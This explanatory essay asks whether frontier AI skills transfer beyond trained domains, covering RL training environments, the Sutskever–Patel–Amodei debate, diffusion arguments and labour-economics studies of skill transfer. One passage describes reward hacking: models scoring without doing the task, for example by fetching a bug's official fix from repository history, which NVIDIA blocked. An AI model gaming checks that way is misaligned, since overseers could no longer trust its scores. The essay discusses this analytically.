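# Will frontier AI's capability gains spread across the economy or stay confined to the domains it is trained on?

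## The question and the background it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models to write, program, reason and operate software, and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As of December 2026, the best models score close to the maximum on several benchmarks that experts designed to be very hard. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Yet only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported in International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Even that share reflects a low bar for counting as a user,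 because the survey behind the estimate asks whether a business used AI in any function in the past two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

This gap has two competing explanations, and both could be partly true. One is that models master the benchmarks, tools and company data that their developers train them on but, unlike a person who changes jobs, carry little of that skill to new work. The other is that the skill is already broad, but diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it exists, is slow. The two explanations lead to different economic forecasts. If skill stays confined, AI will change work one domain at a time, roughly as fast as developers can build training for each. If firms are merely slow to adopt AI, the capability for a much larger change already exists, and the pace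 depends on budgets, permissions and habits.

### How developers make a frontier model

The process has three steps: pretraining on text, reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score, and deployment. The leading labs publish little about their recipes, but NVIDIA, the chip company, gives away the models it trains and described its process at length in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). That paper's outline is a reasonable guide to the rest of the industry, though not to any rival's exact recipe.

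In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nemotron 3 Ultra was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about half of the early mix, and code, mathematics, academic papers, legal texts and material in eleven languages other than English supplied much of the rest. A model's breadth begins in pretraining, but developers already steer it at this stage. When NVIDIA's researchers added purpose-made legal data in a trial on a smaller model, average accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. In another trial, they generated practice questions from the training portions of public benchmarks, excluding the test questions. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while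 the average mathematics score barely changed. The GPQA gain might reflect knowledge of science or familiarity with the style of question, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

After some fine-tuning on worked examples comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. NVIDIA ran this stage across terminal commands, office work, software engineering, web search, mathematics and other areas, with 16 attempts per task. Its method, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in effect grades on a curve. In the simplest form, attempt *i* earns a credit of

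A_i = r_i − r̄,

where r_i is its own score and r̄ is the average score of all the attempts at that task. (Standard versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each success earns +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update raises the probability of the token choices in the successes and lowers that of the choices in the failures.

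If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a useful task needs a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a lab might replace the task with a harder one. RLVR therefore works on abilities that a model already shows occasionally, and developers have to choose tasks that suit the model.

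After training, the model's weights stop changing. NVIDIA released its model as checkpoints, which are files of weights that stay fixed unless someone trains them further. A deployed model can still use the documents and instructions in its current session, which researchers call in-context learning. This pipeline does not include continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Experience can still improve a later version of the model, though this is slower. For instance, the coding-software company Cursor can turn its users' data into training tasks for a later version.

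Those later versions often improve through practice rather than more reading. Releases within one generation share a pretrained base, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out, so the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 came from the training that followed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to such training on a single base model, GPT-4o. Where the next model improves depends a good deal on which tasks the lab has it practise.

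### What an RL environment contains

The practice takes place in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces, programs or websites, each with tasks and a scoring rule. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor sells these environments, describes a legal one. Lawyers from large firms create its world by writing up a scenario from a real project and outlining the messages, emails and files that would surround it. The tools are a working copy of Google Workspace, through which the model reads those files. One task is to work out a tanker company's maximum liability under a petroleum statute. The lawyers also write the scoring rule as a rubric, a list of the features an accurate answer must have, much as a professor would for an essay.

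Some worlds are invented in detail. The data company Turing created a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, whose imaginary staff have salaries, performance reviews and disputes, according to *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a summary by the radio station WOWO of reporting by *The Atlantic*. Other worlds draw on the records of failed companies. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* describes a firm that shuts down start-ups and has arranged nearly 100 sales of their chats, emails and code, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company.

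The scoring rule is the hard part of building a training environment. Mathematics has right answers and code has tests that either pass or fail, but a slide deck can be good or bad in many ways, which makes it hard to score. Even a test that looks sound is open to reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score without doing the task. For example, public code repositories contain their own later history, including the official fix for the bug the model is asked to solve, so NVIDIA's engineers deleted that history from each training copy and blocked the commands that could fetch it again. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as their top requirement, and one added that many website clones are too buggy to be useful. A lab may therefore buy environments for a domain without its model learning to do the work.

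### Who builds them, who buys them, and why labs have to choose

According to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 start-ups sold environments in January 2026. Older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing also sell them, and the labs build some in-house. Kourabi and Patel also report that Anthropic worked with more than a dozen vendors, while OpenAI used fewer but spent more on data overall. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, including some environments.

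According to Barber and Denain's sources, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, a simple website replica costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Foody said that certain labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At the $2,000 per task he mentioned, this would come to $100 million a month, though he is a seller describing his best customers. There is also a market for raw material such as companies' internal data. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that drew on *Business Insider*, reports that the start-up Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on such data in a year and resell it to AI developers.

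Even with that much money, several things stop the labs from training models on every kind of task. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but no comparable stock of scored tasks exists, so people have to build most of them. Computing adds about $2,400 per task, according to an estimate cited by Barber and Denain. Environments also become less useful as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs the finance-environment company Halluminate, told Inc. Russia that their difficulty has to double every six to eight months for frontier models to keep learning from them. Labs also favour work that is both valuable and easy to score, so coding was an early focus and business software is now a fast-growing one.

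NVIDIA's engineers ran into another limit in the training itself. Each batch of training examples has a fixed size, so every new environment leaves fewer examples for the others and weakens the learning signal in each domain. To address this, they trained more than ten specialist models and then combined what these had learned in one main model. The main model wrote an answer, the relevant specialist assigned a probability to every token in it, and the main model's probabilities were adjusted towards the specialist's. In areas without a specialist, they used an earlier version of the main model instead, which may preserve a skill but presumably improves it little.

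One of those specialists handled office work. NVIDIA trained it for the kind of work in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks from 44 occupations. The practice tasks came from a vendor, AfterQuery, and NVIDIA chose them because they were structured like GDPval's. ChinaTalk gives a similar reason for the large volume of purchases, saying that practice in a copy of PowerPoint is often specific to PowerPoint.

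### Transfer, and how to recognise it

Gains from training may stay specific to the work a model practiced, or they may transfer, meaning that the model also improves at work it did not train on. To detect transfer, researchers compare held-in results, which come from the setting used in training, with held-out results, which come from settings the model never trained in.

Foody's talk contains a small example. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks from its own APEX Agents collection, using about $500,000 of computing. The model's score on corporate law in that collection rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, a held-in gain. It also made held-out gains on GDPval and on an older Mercor benchmark without simulated files. These are some evidence of transfer, though Mercor profits when customers believe in transfer. But all three benchmarks consist of professional desk work, so any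 transfer was between similar kinds of tasks.

How far a benchmark is held out from training is a matter of degree. A model that trains on AfterQuery's tasks and then does well on GDPval has not seen any of the benchmark's questions, but it has practised similar tasks. A gain in chemistry after training on contracts, for example, would be much stronger evidence that capability gains spread beyond the domains a model is trained on.

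### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and the economy tend to conflate three claims: models are capable across many kinds of work (breadth); a model can learn an unfamiliar job after deployment, as a new employee does (learning in use); and firms adopt what works (adoption). Any of these can be false while the others are true.

A model can become broadly capable without transferring skills between domains. A lab with enough money could build training environments for law, accounting, logistics and so on until its model handled all of them. Foody describes the labs' task in much these terms, as covering every world, application and task in the economy. Such a model could still fail at learning in use. At a firm with in-house software and unwritten rules about who approves what, it would have to rely on information from the session, because its weights would contain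 nothing about either.

Solving unfamiliar puzzles is some evidence that a model can learn while in use, but doesn't prove it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, cautions that closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world. They also don't test working with other people. Foody's rough guess is that 60 or 70% of the tasks in most jobs involve other people, compared with about 1% of the tests that developers give to models.

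Adoption can fail even when everything else is in place. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Kourabi and Patel think the motive is advertising, since an agent would skip the ads. Making the agent better at shopping would not change that motive. Conversely, firms might adopt AI promptly where it works, such as in programming, and sensibly ignore it where it does not. National figures would then make firms look slow to adopt AI, even though they were using it wherever it worked.

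### What each explanation predicts

If skill is confined to trained domains, experiments that train a model on one kind of work and test it on another should find small gains on the untrained work. Use should also cluster in the domains where labs have spent the most on training, especially coding. If slow adoption is the obstacle, models should pass realistic tests of paid work, including work their developers did not train them for, but still go unused. The slow-adoption account also assumes that skill is broad, in which case scores on unlike tasks should rise together from one model to the next.

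Two of them have other possible explanations. Scores would also rise together if labs bought environments in every domain at once, with no transfer at all. And use might cluster in coding because programmers like new tools and can check the output quickly, regardless of how much the model could help an accountant. Lee's comparison in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows how little a set of scores can settle by itself. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Broad skill would explain why both models are strong in general, but their order could change with the field because the labs trained them on different things. Controlled training experiments are the best way to separate these explanations, because the researchers know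 exactly what went into the training, whereas outsiders seldom know this about commercial models.

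## The arguments on each side

Two people have supplied most of the case for confinement. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers, and also writes essays (he is not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi). Neither has set the argument out formally, but together they make a case with four premises:

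1. Frontier models now gain much of their new skill by practising tasks that labs build for them.
2. This practice does little for a model's performance on work unlike those tasks.
3. A deployed model cannot fill the gaps by learning on the job, as a new employee does.
4. Labs cannot build practice tasks for most of the work in the economy.

If all four hold, capability gains will stay mostly within the work that labs can turn into training tasks, and most of the economy will change slowly.

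Few people in the field dispute that labs now rely heavily on practice. The argument that gains will stay confined to the domains models are trained on also depends on three disputed claims. The first is that practice does not carry over widely; if it did, labs would not have to cover each kind of work. The second is that models do not learn on the job; if they did, they could fill the gaps themselves. The third is that labs cannot build practice for nearly everything; if they could, models would become broadly skilled without any transfer.

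### Whether practice carries over to other work

In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Sutskever found it puzzling that models do well on hard tests while their economic effect lags far behind. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, it brings back the first.

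Sutskever suspects that the choice of training tasks explains much of the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. Developers used all the text they could get for pretraining, but they have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. He thinks they take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests on which the public will judge the model at release. Scores would then rise whether or not the model became more useful. This would matter less if practice on one task made models better at everything, but in his view models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

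Sutskever compared two students. One spends 10,000 hours practising for programming contests, memorises every proof technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because labs collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations on them.

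Sutskever concludes that people may have a better way of learning than AI does. He finds it plausible that evolution prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, but they also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have done the same.

These are analogies rather than measurements, and Sutskever has a stake in the answer because SSI is betting on a different approach from its larger rivals. His comparison also doesn't establish the conclusion about the economy, since a model that generalises far worse than a person could still become broadly skilled by practising far more than any person could.

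Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects roughly this to happen. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he compared it to the early history of pretraining. GPT-1, an OpenAI language model, was trained on a small, narrow body of text, mostly fiction, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a crude linear regression on data it had never seen.

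Amodei thinks reinforcement learning (RL) is on the same path. It started with mathematics contests, then moved on to code and later to many other tasks. "The goal is not to teach the model every possible skill within RL," he told Patel. On this view, labs buy varied environments because variety makes a model general, which is also why they once gathered varied text.

The precedent is a good one, but it has another possible explanation. Patel had suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might not generalise especially well, and might just cover so much that most new questions resemble something in the data. If so, reinforcement learning would need similar coverage, and the parallel is weaker there because the web's text already existed, whereas labs have to pay for most practice tasks. Amodei also said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable results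 to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. His remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

### Why labs teach skills that a good learner could pick up

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that labs pay for environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn such things on the job, teaching them beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close. He points out that people don't practice every piece of software they might ever need before they start work.

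Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present approach to expert systems, programs in which specialists' knowledge was coded by hand as rules. Labs now pay specialists for worked examples and reasoning instead. Millidge took the need for so much expert effort as a sign that models still lack the core of learning, though he changed his forecasts only slightly because of it.

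One reply is that training a model once and copying it is cheaper than having it learn the same thing at every firm. Suppose that teaching a model to use Slack costs $1 million, and that a model able to learn on the job would need $20 of computing to learn it at each new firm. (Both figures are invented.) Once more than 50,000 firms want the model, the single training run is cheaper. A lab would therefore pay for that run even if its model were an excellent learner, so we cannot tell from the spending alone what the lab believes about learning on the job.

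Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. He illustrates this with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, when a human assistant needs only some explanation and a little experience.

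Unlike in the Slack example, only one firm needs the training, so it has nobody to share the cost with. This is a strong argument as long as setting up the training takes skilled people's time. It would weaken if a model could collect the labelled slides, train a small classifier and check the result by itself, a kind of programming task that models are increasingly good at. The economic value of a human-like learner would then depend on how cheaply a model could build such substitutes.

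Another reply is that labs need only build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so the labs' purchases suggest a different plan. But labs also sell products to offices, so they have a commercial reason to teach models PowerPoint whatever they believe about automated research.

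Amodei responds that models may not need human-style learning on the job, because they can read what an employee would have learned. A new programmer might take months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its current session. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thinks broad training and in-context learning may together be enough for AI that matches top experts across digital work, and are at least enough to earn trillions of dollars. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, which he gave a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

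Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to know. He has tried for years to build AI tools for his own podcast, including one that picks the best clips from a transcript. The models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't help them improve over time as he would an employee. He also said that users see performance fall when a session gets very long. Models have since improved at handling long inputs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving details from inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, finding a detail is easier than developing an editor's taste, and a longer session doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Amodei answered that a future model would learn taste by watching past episodes, studying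 the history of edits and asking the staff questions. How well this would work depends on how much of a job a model can learn from records and conversation.

### Grindability, and the test case of computer use

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel added a reason why labs might be unable to build practice environments for most work. He argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a lab can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always starts from the same state. Programming fits well because a lab can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, ask each to add the same feature, and reinforce whatever worked.

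The reason is how reinforcement learning assigns credit. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, grades each attempt against the average for its task, so the model learns nothing from a single attempt. When it makes several attempts in a changing world, the scores differ partly because conditions differed, and it is hard to tell which actions helped. A company founder cannot go back and relaunch the same business a thousand times. Patel's other examples are winning a court case, trading profitably for a day and helping a candidate win an election. In several of these cases, the result also takes months or years to arrive.

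This limit of current methods may not be permanent. Sutskever told Patel that labs could make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. A good value function would let a model learn more from each attempt, though someone would still have to train it for fields where the early signs are ambiguous.

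Patel's main evidence was computer use, meaning operating ordinary software and websites through the screen. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, yet he thought progress had been much slower than in programming or mathematics. One possible cause was that a thousand agents could not practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Labs could build replica websites, but this was laborious. Patel acknowledged others, including the scarcity of good visual data in pretraining and the space video takes up in a session (about a million tokens an hour).

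Computer use has since improved a good deal, and it was already improving before he wrote. Amodei recalled in February 2026 that Anthropic's first computer-use model had scored perhaps 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, and that its models had reached 65–70% some fifteen months later. In September, OpenAI reported these results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
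|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Time per OSWorld 2.0 task, in simulation | about 75 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, locating items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

These gains are hard to call slow, although the AutomationBench score is still below half. But they fit Patel's argument, which predicts better scores on tasks that labs can simulate. He expected computer use to improve greatly once AI could build faithful replicas of applications, and OpenAI's OSWorld figures come from a subset of tasks that run without internet access, which a lab can copy and reset. OpenAI also credits its gains in professional work partly to training aimed at professional settings. The results would count against Patel's argument only if they came with similar gains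 in work that labs cannot simulate.

Patel considers it "an open empirical question" whether such gains are possible. He describes the labs as betting that enough practice in resettable environments will produce an agent that can plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills within a session. It could then run a business without having practiced running one. Human founders and trial lawyers don't get a thousand identical attempts either. Grindability therefore limits the spread of AI only to the extent that skills learned in practice fail to carry over to other work.

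As evidence that skills fail to transfer, Patel cites Amodei's remark that models may get worse on inputs longer than those they handled in training. He takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining an engineering problem with input length, and a model's trouble with longer inputs is weak evidence about whether skill in law would help it with logistics.

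### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Patel also rejects slow diffusion, the main rival explanation for low use of AI outside programming. In his December 2025 essay, he calls it "cope", meaning a comforting excuse for missing capability. He argues that firms hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. An AI worker with human abilities would be much easier to take on, he says, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm happy with one copy could start another. He also points out that the labs' revenue was tiny compared with the wages of the world's office workers.

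He supports this with an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes says that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy straight away, and that sufficiently human-like AI could do the same. The forecast depends largely on whether one compares AI to a new technology or to an immigrant. New technologies take decades to spread because firms have to reorganise around them, but a capable newcomer fits into existing jobs or finds new ones.

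In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) argues that AI would spread quickly if it could do what ambitious adults do, including learning new skills and founding companies. It would not have to wait for cautious firms to adopt it, because it could start competitors. Byrnes adds that no such AI exists yet. Patel reasons in the other direction, inferring from AI's slow spread that models lack these abilities.

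That inference works only if little else could hold back a capable worker. Immigrants can sign contracts, open bank accounts and answer in court for their mistakes, which an AI agent cannot do in its own name. Even with that legal standing, a foreign doctor often has to requalify before practising. The argument is more convincing for ordinary office work, where few such barriers exist. Where it succeeds, it shows only that models lack something employers need, which might be reliability or lasting memory rather than the ability to carry skill from one field to another.

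Amodei told Patel that diffusion is real, and described adoption as fast "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months sooner. The large company has to put it through legal review and security checks, persuade its leaders to pay for it, and roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers. Amodei is describing his own company's product, but both kinds of firm can buy the same model, so capability can't easily explain the difference in timing unless large companies' code is harder for the model to work on.

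The delay in this example lasts months, in a field with technically skilled users. Amodei doesn't claim that diffusion explains everything. He told Patel that AI had not yet reached artificial general intelligence, but guessed that models would match the best experts across digital work within one to three years. Even then, he thinks, trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two, or at a stretch five.

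In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer wait. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish three stages that each move at their own pace: inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. In Narayanan's example from programming, the invention is the language model, the product is a code editor with AI built in, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps. In safety-critical and other consequential fields, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades, because institutions and regulators also have to adapt.

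Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis does not depend on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it strange that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, had won them new readers. In May 2026, in the newsletter named after their essay, they again based the argument on the time needed to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. A day later, in a post with three co-authors, they accepted that evidence was mounting of agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help.

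That post was about Google's announcement that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in model fees. The post noted that simple operating systems are common student projects, so the agents might have relied on patterns memorised in training. If so, the result would be weak evidence that they can write new kinds of software. Sutskever has the same worry about test scores. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Patel mainly about what would happen if this problem were solved. Patel thinks that a human-like learner would spread very quickly, while they expect the institutional delays to remain.

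Kapoor and Narayanan also see a gap between what a model can do and what it does dependably. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that handles nine invoices in ten correctly is impressive in a demonstration but may be useless to an accounts department that cannot tell which one is wrong. Patel would presumably call this missing capability, while Kapoor and Narayanan see it as slow diffusion, part of the long work of turning a model into a product.

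The two explanations can also reinforce each other. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that they assume progress in many fields requires feedback from real-world use. Self-driving cars are the standard example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found its cars honking at one another in the middle of the night after they crowded into a car park, a problem its engineers were unlikely to foresee in a simulator. Patel similarly says that deployment reveals the most valuable things a model could learn. If both are right, cautious adoption deprives developers of the experience they need to improve the model, and the model's faults then justify further caution.

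### What each side needs, and what would refute it

The growth rate of AI use outside programming, a common form of evidence, does little to settle the question. Slow growth could equally mean that models lack the skills or that firms are cautious. Fast growth would not show that skills had transferred, because labs might have trained models on tasks from each new field. Ruling out either position would require more specific evidence.

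| Position | Premise it needs | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever: models generalise poorly | Practice helps little with unlike work | Training on a few kinds of work brings similar gains in unrelated kinds |
| Patel: broad automation is far off | Models cannot pick up a particular workplace's skills, and labs cannot supply them cheaply | Models match established staff at many firms with private systems, without costly training for each firm |
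| Amodei: breadth of practice brings generality | Gains on untrained work grow as practice becomes more varied | Labs add many new domains, and the domains they leave out barely improve |
| Patel and Byrnes: human-like AI would spread at once | Institutions do little to hold back a capable worker | AI does whole jobs as well as staff and for less money, yet firms that are free to use it leave it idle for years |
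| Narayanan and Kapoor: diffusion in consequential fields takes decades | Products, organisations and rules change slowly even when AI is capable | Hospitals, courts or banks hand over much of their work within a few years of AI becoming able to do it |

The case for confinement also assumes that people carry skills well from one job to another. Sutskever and Patel treat human workers as the standard of good generalisation, but that comparison is weaker if people transfer less skill than the two men suppose. Patel notes that, according to many employers, new staff take six months or more to become worth what they cost. If a capable adult needs that long in an unfamiliar workplace, a model's poor performance on its first day there is weak evidence that its skill is unusually narrow.

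## How much skill people carry from one job to the next

Labour economists have spent decades estimating how much of their skill people can use in a new job, mostly by tracking their pay. They estimate that people can use most of it when the new job resembles the old one, and much less when the work is very different. People who move to very different work then need months, and sometimes years, to learn the skills they lack.

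### General, firm-specific and task-specific skill

Economists use the term human capital for the skills that make a worker productive. Gary Becker's 1964 book *Human Capital* distinguished general human capital, which is useful to many employers, from firm-specific human capital, which is useful to only one. Literacy is general, while knowing which manager has to approve a purchase is firm-specific. In 2004, Gibbons and Waldman added task-specific human capital, which people build by doing particular tasks and can use in any job that involves those tasks. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker can therefore use more of these skills than one who becomes a baker.

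Some skill that looks specific to a firm may be an unusual mixture of general skills. Lazear (2003) proposed in *Firm-Specific Human Capital* that every skill is useful at some other firm, but that firms combine skills in different proportions. A company that sells payroll software in Finland might need someone who knows programming, tax law and Finnish. Many employers want one of these skills, but few want all three.

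Patel argues that most jobs depend on skills peculiar to one company. If those skills are combinations of other skills, a model that already has those may have little left to learn. But a model cannot learn them from training elsewhere if they consist of unwritten facts about the firm.

### Measuring the distance between two occupations

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, estimated how much task-specific skill workers keep when they change occupations. They used a German survey, run four times between 1979 and 1999, in which roughly 30,000 employees each time reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, calculating, selling or teaching. They combined it with German social security records of the jobs and wages of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. The analysis covers only men in West Germany.

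For each of 64 occupations, the survey gives the share of workers who do each task. For instance, 91% of teachers teach or train others, and so do 34% of bakers. The 19 shares form a profile, *q*, and the distance between occupations A and B is

distance = 1 − Σ(q_A × q_B) / √(Σq_A² × Σq_B²),

where each sum runs over the 19 tasks. The distance is 0 when two occupations use the tasks in the same proportions and 1 when they have no task in common. Suppose there were only two tasks, calculating and repairing. In one occupation 80% of workers calculate and 20% repair things, and in the other the figures are reversed. The fraction is then (0.16 + 0.16) / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.47, so the distance is 0.53.

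The most distant pair in the data is banker and unskilled construction worker, at 0.939. Gathmann and Schönberg assumed that someone who moves between these two keeps no task-specific skill, and that the share kept rises in a straight line as the distance shrinks. This gives the following shares:

| Move | Distance | Task-specific skill kept |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to chemist or physicist | 0.037 | 96% |
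| Salesperson to office clerk | 0.077 | 92% |
| Assembler to warehouse keeper | 0.372 | 60% |
| Banker to unskilled construction worker | 0.939 | 0% |

Nobody tested these workers' skills, so the shares depend on the assumption behind them. However, Gathmann and Schönberg could check whether distance predicted pay. Among graduates who moved to a very similar occupation, those who had earned 10% more in the old job earned about 3.4% more in the new one. After the most distant moves, the old wage barely predicted the new one. This is what one would expect if skill carried over to similar work and was less useful in more different work.

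Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of how much pay a worker loses by changing occupation. For graduates whose workplaces had closed, each year in an occupation added about 1% to pay through skill tied to that occupation, which a worker loses in any change of occupation, and about 2.3% through task-specific skill. A graduate engineer who loses their job after ten years and becomes a chemist keeps 9.6 of the ten years of task-specific skill, so the loss is 10 × 1% + 0.4 × 2.3%, or about 11% of pay. A graduate banker who loses their job after ten years and becomes a construction labourer keeps none, so the loss is 10 × 1% + 10 × 2.3%, or about 33%. (Both sums ignore compounding.) Gathmann and Schönberg did a similar calculation for less extreme moves and got 12.3% for a close one and 30.1% for a distant one.

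Even the banker would keep the benefit of general experience, which accounted for 46% of graduates' wage growth over their first ten years of work. Task-specific skill accounted for 40%, though the published version of the paper, *How General Is Human Capital?* (2010), put its contribution at up to 52%. These figures are imprecise. Using another method to correct for people choosing which jobs they move to, the paper estimated that a year of task-specific skill was worth 6.8% of a graduate's pay in one sample and 0.9% in another.

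People also tend to avoid distant moves. The median distance moved was 0.38, compared with 0.51 if workers had picked new occupations at random, in proportion to the number of jobs in each. The tendency is moderate, though. A quarter of moves covered a distance of about 0.6 or more, and a worker who moved 0.6 would keep only 37% of their task-specific skill. Workers, especially graduates, made shorter moves as their careers went on.

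Other studies also suggest that the kind of work matters more than the employer. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that five years of experience in an occupation is associated with wages 12–20% higher, other things being equal. Once they accounted for this, time with an employer or in an industry made relatively little difference. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson described each job by four basic skills. Among Americans who had lost their jobs, wage losses depended more on whether the new job needed a different mix of skills than on whether it had a different occupation or industry code.

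### What happens to people who lose their jobs

People often quit a job for better pay, and the higher pay can hide a loss of skill. Economists therefore focus especially on displaced workers, who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as a workplace closing.

In *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*, Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) studied 12,160 displaced German workers, using records from 1975 to 2010. They matched each worker with a "statistical twin" who had not lost their job but had the same occupation, education level and sex, worked in the same sector and part of the country, and had similar earlier pay. A quarter of the displaced workers changed occupation straight away, compared with fewer than 3% of the twins. Over the next fifteen years, those who found work in their old occupation lost an average of 8.7% of their previous earnings,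 while those who changed occupation lost 16.5%.

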